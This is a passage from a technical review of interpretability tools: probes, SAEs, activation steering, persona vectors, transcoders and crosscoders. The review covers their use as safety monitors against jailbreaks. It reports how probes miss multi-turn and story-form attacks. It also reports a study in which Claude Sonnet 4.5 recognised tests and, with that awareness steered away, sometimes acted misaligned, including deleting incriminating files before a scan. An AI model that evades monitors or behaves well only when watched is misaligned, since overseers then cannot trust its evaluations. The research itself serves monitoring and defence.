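In the example above, this moves the true statements from (7, 5) and (3, 1) to (6, 6) and (2, 2), and leaves the false ones at (5, 5) and (1, 1). The old probe now gives all four the same score, but a new probe that calls everything above (1.5, 1.5) true would still get three of them right. The method therefore keeps training probes and removing their directions until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. In this example, the second removal would move all four statements to (0, 0). To check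 for such unintended loss of information in real models, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions.

Researchers tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on predicting words in a sentence. The words were visible in this version of the test, so BERT normally got 94% right. Accuracy fell to 12% when the researchers removed detailed part-of-speech information, but only to 56% when they removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy returned to 93% when they supplied the correct part of speech separately and retrained the output stage, so BERT was probably using part-of-speech information.

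A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to how much removing a property hurt word prediction. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance doesn't prove that the information is unused, because the model may contain a second copy in a form that the probes miss.

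### The contest with sparse autoencoders

SAEs offered a way to improve on ordinary probes. An SAE probe is a classifier that takes an SAE's features as input instead of raw activations. If the features match real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to fit noise and coincidences.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they trained logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard methods that used the raw activations of the same model, Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved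 test results. With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

The researchers then made the conditions harder, where they expected SAEs to help:

- With as few as two training examples, or with positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain.
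- With up to half of the training labels flipped, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.
- On eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, SAE probes often generalized worse.

In one of those eight datasets, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

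The choice of baseline also mattered. SAE probes that looked only at a prompt's last token won on 2.2% of datasets. When they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, they won on 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore added an attention probe, which learns which tokens to count:

score = sum over tokens of aₜ (v · xₜ), with aₜ proportional to exp(q · xₜ)

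The direction q sets each token's weight, and v classifies. Against this baseline, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The two lead authors, signing as Subhash and Josh, had already published a post arguing that SAE probes were good for "absolutely something". They later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative". *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also suggests that an SAE's accuracy in reconstructing activations may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

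The same study compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs did have one success, a single feature for ungrammatical text that did better than logistic regression on sentences that a standard grammar dataset had apparently mislabeled.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to practical safety work. They trained probes to detect harmful intent on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on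 the new prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it well but generalized worse than the probe on raw activations, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. Ordinary linear probes also did worse out of distribution when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. But the team also learned from an SAE feature that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and it removed this difference before training any of the probes it compared. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks. The team cut back its SAE research because of this and similar studies.

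Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Nguyen et al., 2025) reports the opposite result. The researchers used probes to detect names, addresses and other personal data in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, they trained the probes on synthetic messages, but the probes had to work on real ones. SAE probes handled this change better than ordinary probes and attention probes, and Rakuten deployed them. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model running alongside the agent. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers prompted the same model to do the job.

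Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a stake in the outcome, but it also reports that an even smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, matched or beat the SAE probes. Unlike in the earlier comparisons, the probes classified single tokens instead of whole prompts, much of the text was Japanese, the SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the model's size, and the classifiers weren't linear. Any of these differences might explain the result, so SAE probes seem worth trying when the training data is unlike the real data, but ordinary probes remain the better default.

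### Probes on live traffic

Companies want to catch dangerous requests without running a second large model on every conversation. A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, but real prompts can run to a million tokens, and the standard probe design failed on long prompts.

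That design averages the scores of all tokens. If ten tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and 90 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is −0.1 and the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long prompt has more tokens that could cause a false alarm. The team's preferred design, the rolling attention probe, is a compromise. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average.

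| Method | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

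The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The rolling attention probe's error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.38%, but made training 22 times as expensive. A combined system, which runs Flash only when the probe's output is uncertain, had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide.

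Other shifts still caused serious failures. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini, but that their techniques give little protection against attackers who adapt.

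Anthropic added probes to a system that had worked without them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original, in which separate language models screened conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. The screening added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the new system, in which a linear probe screens every exchange first. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier model.

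The probe scores each token as the model writes, but the training labels cover only whole exchanges. A harmful answer may begin with harmless text, which the probe shouldn't have to score as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window and use a training objective that gives more weight to the most relevant tokens. The new system needs about one fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier. Probes account for only part of this reduction, since a two-stage system without them had already cut computation by a factor of 5.4. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that consistently drew detailed answers to all the target questions.

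### Why probes lasted, and whether they compound

Probes take little compute to train and run, and their scores are easy to compare. They also depend on few assumptions. A probe needs labeled examples and a property that a linear classifier can pick out, but it doesn't require superposition to be real or neurons to have clear meanings, so it can still work if theories about how networks store concepts turn out to be wrong. But someone must know what to look for. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to label, and recommends building a dataset when the target is clear.

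A method can stay in use for a decade without helping anyone make better tools. Anthropic's production probe still uses the weighted sum from 2016, but adds smoothing, a new training objective and the option of reading several layers at once. Probe weights are specific to one layer of one model, so researchers normally train new ones, and the evidence for artifact reuse is weak.

New probes draw heavily on earlier designs. Kramár and colleagues credit the linear probe to Alain and Bengio and the attention probe to Kantamneni's group, and they combine the attention probe with windowed averages from another 2025 paper. The attention probe thus went from a stronger baseline for testing SAEs to part of a monitoring tool within a year. It probably helped that Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda worked on both the Kantamneni and Kramár studies. Later work also draws heavily on earlier lessons about testing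 probes. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks and tests of causal use as standard practice.

The Gemini experiments also show a capability gain. The error fell from 6.18% with the averaged linear probe to 3.53% with attention and 2.64% with rolling attention, while the monitored model and the test stayed the same, so better language models can't explain the improvement. But attention, windowed maximums and two-stage classifiers all came from mainstream machine learning, and engineers who had never read the probing literature might have combined them in much the same way.

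There is little sign that each probe makes the next one faster to develop. Kramár and colleagues did give an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites and tests code, and it found a design about as good as their own. The existing probe was the starting point, but AlphaEvolve provided the automation. Probes therefore pass the tests for design inheritance, lesson inheritance and capability gain, but their progress has accumulated steadily rather than compounded.

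## Activation steering, from activation addition to persona vectors

Activation steering can use the same direction as a difference-of-means probe, but adds that direction to the activations instead of using it to classify them. Researchers have reworked the method several times since 2023, often naming a predecessor and saying what was wrong with it, so steering is a good place to look for tools that build on each other.

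### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Before 2023, researchers had already shifted activations to change a model's output, for example to make an image generator add smiles. In language models, one 2022 method needed a separate optimization run for every new steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the optimization with a subtraction. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second set of activations from the first at one layer. It then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt.

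Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector at the best layer made the model write about weddings over 90% of the time, up from about 2%.

Two prompts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with love or weddings, and a single subtraction keeps all of those differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (often cited as Rimsky and colleagues), reported that activation addition didn't work consistently across behaviors and prompts. Their version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages over hundreds of pairs:

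v = average over all pairs of (activations on the positive example − activations on the negative example)

steered activations = x + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α steers away from the behavior. Suppose a layer has two activations, and only the first has anything to do with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them:

| Pair | Sycophantic answer | Honest answer | Difference |
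|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (1, 3) | (4, −1) |

The average difference is (3, 0). With α = 1, adding it moves an activation of (1, 2) to (4, 2). Adding the vector from the first pair alone would move it to (4, 4), needlessly changing the second component.

CAA also makes the members of each pair more alike, since both contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors on Llama 2 Chat, including corrigibility, which here means accepting changes the developers want to make. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised it to 0.79, and the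 prompt and added vector together raised it to 0.93. Adding the sycophancy vector did not raise the sycophancy score, which went from 0.63 to 0.60. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, but larger multipliers on the vectors made the model's writing worse.

Between these two papers, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) made steering part of a wider research program. It took a "top-down" approach, studying concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the approach into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes the activations to steer the model. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) made a smaller refinement. It subtracts the average activations over a sample of training text, so users don't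 have to supply an opposite of what they want.

### Persona vectors and steering during training

Someone still had to collect the examples until 2025, when Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and three colleagues automated this step with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The user only has to describe the trait in ordinary language, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The vector is again a difference between two averages. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for example, combines 20 prompts with five phrasings of an instruction such as "be evil" to get 100 responses per persona, and uses a language model to judge how strongly responses express the trait.

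Researchers can use persona vectors to monitor a model, because the position of its activations along a vector indicates how strongly it is expressing the trait. The vectors can also help during finetuning, when a model may pick up unwanted traits from its training data. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. If the vector already makes the model sycophantic, for example, training on sycophantic examples shifts the weights less toward sycophancy.

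Concept ablation during finetuning does nearly the opposite, ablating the directions for unwanted concepts throughout training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang developed it in a project that Google DeepMind supervised. They wanted to keep a model from learning a misleading pattern in its training data without changing the data, and several earlier attempts had failed. The method can be used to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

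Researchers have since extended steering to other stages of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracts vectors at successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, to see when traits emerge and whether they persist. *VSPO* (2026) steers a model during reinforcement learning, so that the steered responses help shape its lasting behavior.

### The assistant axis

Chat models normally play a helpful assistant, but they can slip into other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used methods similar to those for persona vectors to map these characters. The researchers asked three open models to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. After discarding responses that were out of character, they averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the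 roles varied most ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones such as consultants and reviewers. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average over the roles.

The axis was useful for tracking "persona drift". In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted away from it. Models farther from the assistant end were more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

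Adding a fixed vector at every token would also push a model that was behaving normally. Lu and colleagues therefore used activation capping, which acts only when the model has drifted too far:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along the axis. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. An activation of (1, 3) has a position of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, which is 2 too low. The formula therefore adds 2v, giving (2.2, 4.6), whose position is 5. If the position is already 5 or more, nothing changes.

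Capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without reducing overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The researchers used the same tests to choose the layers and τ, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

### AxBench

Most early studies of steering tested a few methods on a few behaviors, so it was hard to tell which method was best. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen methods on the same task. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and generated 144 training examples per concept. Each method then had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the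 harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method that fills the answer with the concept and ignores the question therefore scores zero. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method could detect the concept in text.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
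|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best finetuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a common cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, and its lead grew on the larger model. Linear artificial tomography, the method from Zou and colleagues, subtracts activations in random pairs and finds the direction in which the differences vary most. It did worse than subtracting one average activation from another. For every method, a larger multiplier made the model worse at following instructions.

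The linear probe detected the concept very well but steered the model very badly. A probe's direction can include corrections for irrelevant information, such as statement length in the earlier example. Those corrections help with classification, but adding them to the activations changes something unrelated to the concept. Researchers in brain imaging described a similar problem in 2014. Jørgensen and Hansen cite that work in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) to explain why they steer with the part of an SAE that writes a feature rather than the part that detects it.

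Jørgensen and Hansen think AxBench was unfair to SAEs because its concepts came from automatic labels, which often miss what a feature does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains at least part of the poor result. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the topic tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. These features steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting still worked better, and it also scored higher than before, probably because the new topics were simpler. With carefully selected features, SAEs therefore look much better than AxBench's results suggested, but selecting them takes labeled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

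### Side effects

Steering can have side effects even when it works as intended. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) list earlier studies in which successful steering also weakened a model's refusals. They tested preventative steering, which Chen and Arditi had recommended because it preserves MMLU scores.

Tang and colleagues trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination and added the hallucination vector during training. At the highest steering strength, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B complied with fell from 61% to 22%. For two Qwen models, it fell from 72% to 4% and from 91% to 6%. The models' hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above, so the vector affected refusals more than hallucinations. The training data had probably weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have partly reversed this.

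The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied by benchmark. In the larger Qwen model, the attack success rate on one benchmark stayed at 48%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on another rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores barely changed in any of these experiments, so a test of general ability would not have revealed these effects. Each result comes from a single training run, which makes the small changes hard to interpret.

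*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some pairs of traits interfered destructively when the researchers steered both at once. The standard extraction procedure did not work for other traits, though the researchers could recover a direction by using a vector from a related finetuned model. The paper therefore rejects the common picture of persona vectors as a set of sliders.

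Google DeepMind also cites a finding that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction, which may help explain why vectors for other traits often disturb refusal.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests new models in artificial scenarios where they could misbehave. On one set of 100 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions about 11% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of cases that it seemed to be in a test. If it behaved well only because it recognized the test, the 0% rate would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

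Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers subtracted vectors for evaluation awareness. Some vectors were SAE features, and four came from single pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting any of the vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most of the vectors led to misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of scenarios, and the most effective reached 8% or 9%. In one scenario, an upcoming scan could have exposed the model's own misconduct, and the model refused to delete the incriminating files without steering but deleted them with it.

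The commonly cited rise in misalignment, from 0% to roughly 8%, comes from the strongest of several vectors on one set of scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate rose from 0% to a few percent. In a test about financial crimes, where the model had mentioned testing only 10% of the time, the rate stayed at 0%. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly. Anthropic concluded that the final model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests, but that the model had also really improved.

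This conclusion has a possible flaw. Suppose the vector is a mixture of "this is a test" and "behave ethically". Subtracting it would then make the model less ethical, even if the model had never cared whether it was in a test. Anthropic checked for this and related problems in several ways:

- The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behavior, and the SAE features didn't seem to encode ethics. This makes a mixture less likely, but Anthropic says it "cannot definitively rule out" the possibility.
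- Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones, reduced mentions of testing less and caused no misaligned actions. So a strong push in any direction isn't enough. However, random features can't show whether the chosen ones are mixtures, and the researchers didn't scale the prompt-pair vectors to a common size.
- The researchers also looked at 1,000 responses from the earlier version without steering. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misaligned behavior slightly better than chance. This suggests that they matter in normal operation, but a feature that mixed awareness with ethics would predict misbehavior too.

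The financial-crimes result is some evidence against a mixture, since a vector that simply made the model less ethical might be expected to do so there too. Google DeepMind doubts that a mixture explains the result but calls it an important confounder to check for. A stronger test would use a model whose behavior outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports training model organisms that act differently in evaluations, which could make such a test possible.

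Google DeepMind found it striking that, after all the effort put into SAEs, a vector from a single pair of prompts had worked best. In longer simulated conversations, though, an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content was among the most effective vectors. Another Anthropic system card has its own section on inhibiting evaluation awareness, so the method has been used more than once. It is still needed, since Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

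### How much the method improved

The arithmetic hardly changed from activation addition to the assistant axis. CAA, persona vectors and the assistant axis all subtract one average from another. Later researchers found better examples to average over and new uses for the resulting vector, such as monitoring, training and capping. The methods also became more convenient, and much of that came from language models, which now write the prompts and judge the responses. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 helped Lu and colleagues write their list of roles.

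It is also doubtful that activation addition was essential. Turner and colleagues say that Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2023. According to Panickssery and colleagues, that method already used the difference between two averages. In 2025, when Anthropic steered a frontier model before its release, single pairs of prompts were enough, as they had been in 2023.

The clearest technical improvement, ReFT-r1, came from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues introduced it in AxBench, and it trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. It scored 0.543 on steering, while a linear probe scored 0.098 and a vector trained only for steering scored 0.026. The models and the test were the same, so the gain came from combining two existing training objectives. Lu and colleagues still used averages, which are easier to compute and need no training.

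Of the four tests, steering does best on design inheritance. Later methods build explicitly on earlier ones, and the same people often worked on successive steps. Alexander Turner co-wrote the papers on activation addition and CAA, and Lindsey co-wrote those on persona vectors and the assistant axis. Artifact reuse is stronger than it was for probes, because Tang and colleagues ran the persona-vector pipeline unmodified, though the vectors themselves are usually specific to one model. Lesson inheritance is less consistent. Checks on general ability and comparisons with random vectors have carried over, but even Anthropic tuned its steering strengths "ad hoc". ReFT-r1 shows a capability gain on a fixed task, although it still performs worse than prompting.

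A largely automatic method for making persona vectors made it practical to produce hundreds of them, and comparing hundreds of them led to the assistant axis. This is modest evidence of compounding, since an existing tool sped up the creation of another. But it is only one example, and better language models were responsible for much of the speedup.

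## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

Probes and steering vectors usually start with a concept that a researcher has chosen. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search a model's activations for concepts that nobody has named yet, and by 2024 they had become one of the field's biggest investments. Later tools are unusually easy to trace back to SAEs, because each is an earlier design with one or two parts changed.

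### From image patches to language models

The idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns that they could combine, a few at a time, to rebuild patches of nature photographs. Most of the patterns they found were short edges at various positions and angles, much like those that trigger cells in the brain's primary visual cortex. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs directly to this work and to later research on sparse coding, which means describing data with a few active elements.

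Olshausen and Field's method solves a small optimization problem for each new picture to decide which patterns to use. An SAE instead learns an encoder that makes this decision in one step, which is much faster but less accurate. For a list of activations x, it computes:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, each column of D is that feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Training minimizes:

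loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of all feature strengths)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalizes using many features. The directions have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with long directions.

Suppose x has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two simple combinations rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly. One uses the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a total of 7. The other uses only the third feature, at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favors the single feature. But the penalty also pushes that feature's strength slightly below the correct value. The loss is lowest at 4.95, where the squared error is only 0.0025 and the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.495. Researchers call this shrinkage,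 and it caused more problems in a later tool.

In 2023, Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model, and another group trained them on small models with several layers. Both reported that the features were easier to interpret than neurons. The next year, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers held it at a very high strength, the model claimed to be the bridge. In a progress update from this period, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on SAEs.

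Much of the work in 2024 went into better ways of keeping features sparse. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty that causes shrinkage. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones. JumpReLU switches off any feature below a learned threshold.

It was hard to tell whether a new design was better in any way that mattered. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* that they had no gold standard for judging a dictionary, so they used the training loss as a proxy. Artificial data can provide a gold standard because its true features are known. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on such data in 2026, the SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features.

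### What the reconstruction leaves out

A more direct check is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model carry on, and see how much worse it gets at predicting text. Researchers often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with activations set to zero − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 2.4 and the loss with zeroed activations is 12, the score is 96%. Even a poor reconstruction gets a high score, because zeroing the activations practically destroys the model. Reconstruction errors look worse when measured in training compute. With OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE from 2024, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. That SAE reconstructed activations at only one layer, and following a computation through the model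 requires reconstructions at many layers.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the loss rose significantly even with SAEs trained using gradients from the language model. They instead left the SAE unchanged and finetuned the language model to work better with it. This improves the fit, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one people use.

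### Four changes to one design

| Tool | What it kept | What changed | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | the SAE's encoder, decoder and sparsity | it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input | reconstructing its own input |
| Crosscoder | the SAE's goal of reconstructing activations | one dictionary covers several layers or models | separate dictionaries |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the transcoder's target | a feature can write to every later MLP output | the limit of one layer per feature |
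| Attribution graph | transcoder features and a method for measuring their connections | it joins the features into a map | coverage of more than one prompt |

### Transcoders

SAE features before and after an MLP layer don't show how the layer turned one set into the other. According to the abstract of *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a full account of the connections between features becomes intractably large. Researchers can measure how much a feature for Polish surnames contributed to a later feature on one prompt, but that contribution might differ on another prompt.

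*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) developed an idea that Anthropic and another group had proposed but not explored. A transcoder uses the SAE's formulas for f and x̂, but x is now the input to the MLP layer, and training compares x̂ with the layer's output. The transcoder's features can then stand in for the neurons. The direct effect of an earlier feature i on a later feature j, leaving attention aside, is:

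effect = (strength of i) × (direction i writes · direction j reads)

Only the first factor, the strength of feature i, depends on the prompt. If the second factor is 1.5, feature i contributes 3 when its strength is 2 and 0.75 when its strength is 0.5. Researchers can therefore study the connection itself without starting again for each prompt.

Transcoders also seem to have more interpretable features. As *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports, Paulo and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoder features had higher interpretability scores on average than SAE features, although the transcoders sometimes had a higher reconstruction loss. Adding a skip connection, a plain linear map from the layer's input to its output, fixed this:

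x̂ = Df + Wx + c

The skip connection lowered the loss without making the features less interpretable. Interpretability scores are weak evidence that transcoders capture what the model computes, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from untrained networks. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* still built on skip transcoders to test features that are either on or off.

### Crosscoders, and differences that weren't there

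A concept often stays in the residual stream for many layers, and separate SAEs will find it again at each one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical example in which three concepts turn into 13 SAE features. Their crosscoder has one set of features for all the layers, but gives each feature a separate direction in each layer:

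f = ReLU(sum over layers of Eₗxₗ + b)

reconstruction of layer l = Dₗf + cₗ

A crosscoder's penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its directions. An older method by Yun and colleagues required a feature to keep the same direction throughout the model. A crosscoder lets the direction change between layers, which mattered because most features' directions changed substantially.

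On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. But each crosscoder feature takes 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE feature, because it reads from and writes to every layer. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

A crosscoder can also read layers from different models. In model diffing, researchers train one on a base model and its finetuned version to see what finetuning changed. If a feature's direction has almost zero length in the base model, finetuning seems to have added the concept. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* soon applied the method to Gemma 2 2B. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tended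 to activate often and respond to a mixture of things, which made them hard to interpret.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features weren't exclusive to the chat model. One reason they looked exclusive is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 3 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, and λ is 1. Including the concept in the base model's reconstruction would remove a squared error of 0.16 but add a penalty of 0.4, so training sets its direction for the base model to zero. The concept then looks new, although the base model already had it. The other reason is that a crosscoder may describe the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a different combination of features in the base model, which the penalty doesn't discourage.

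To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed to belong only to the chat model and calculated how much of it would best explain the base model's activations:

ratio = (best multiplier for the base model) / (best multiplier for the chat model)

A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. The researchers could distinguish the two causes by calculating separate ratios for the reconstruction and the leftover error. Most of the 3,176 features that the original type of crosscoder had labeled as belonging only to the chat model failed this test. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on the length of directions, largely avoided both problems.

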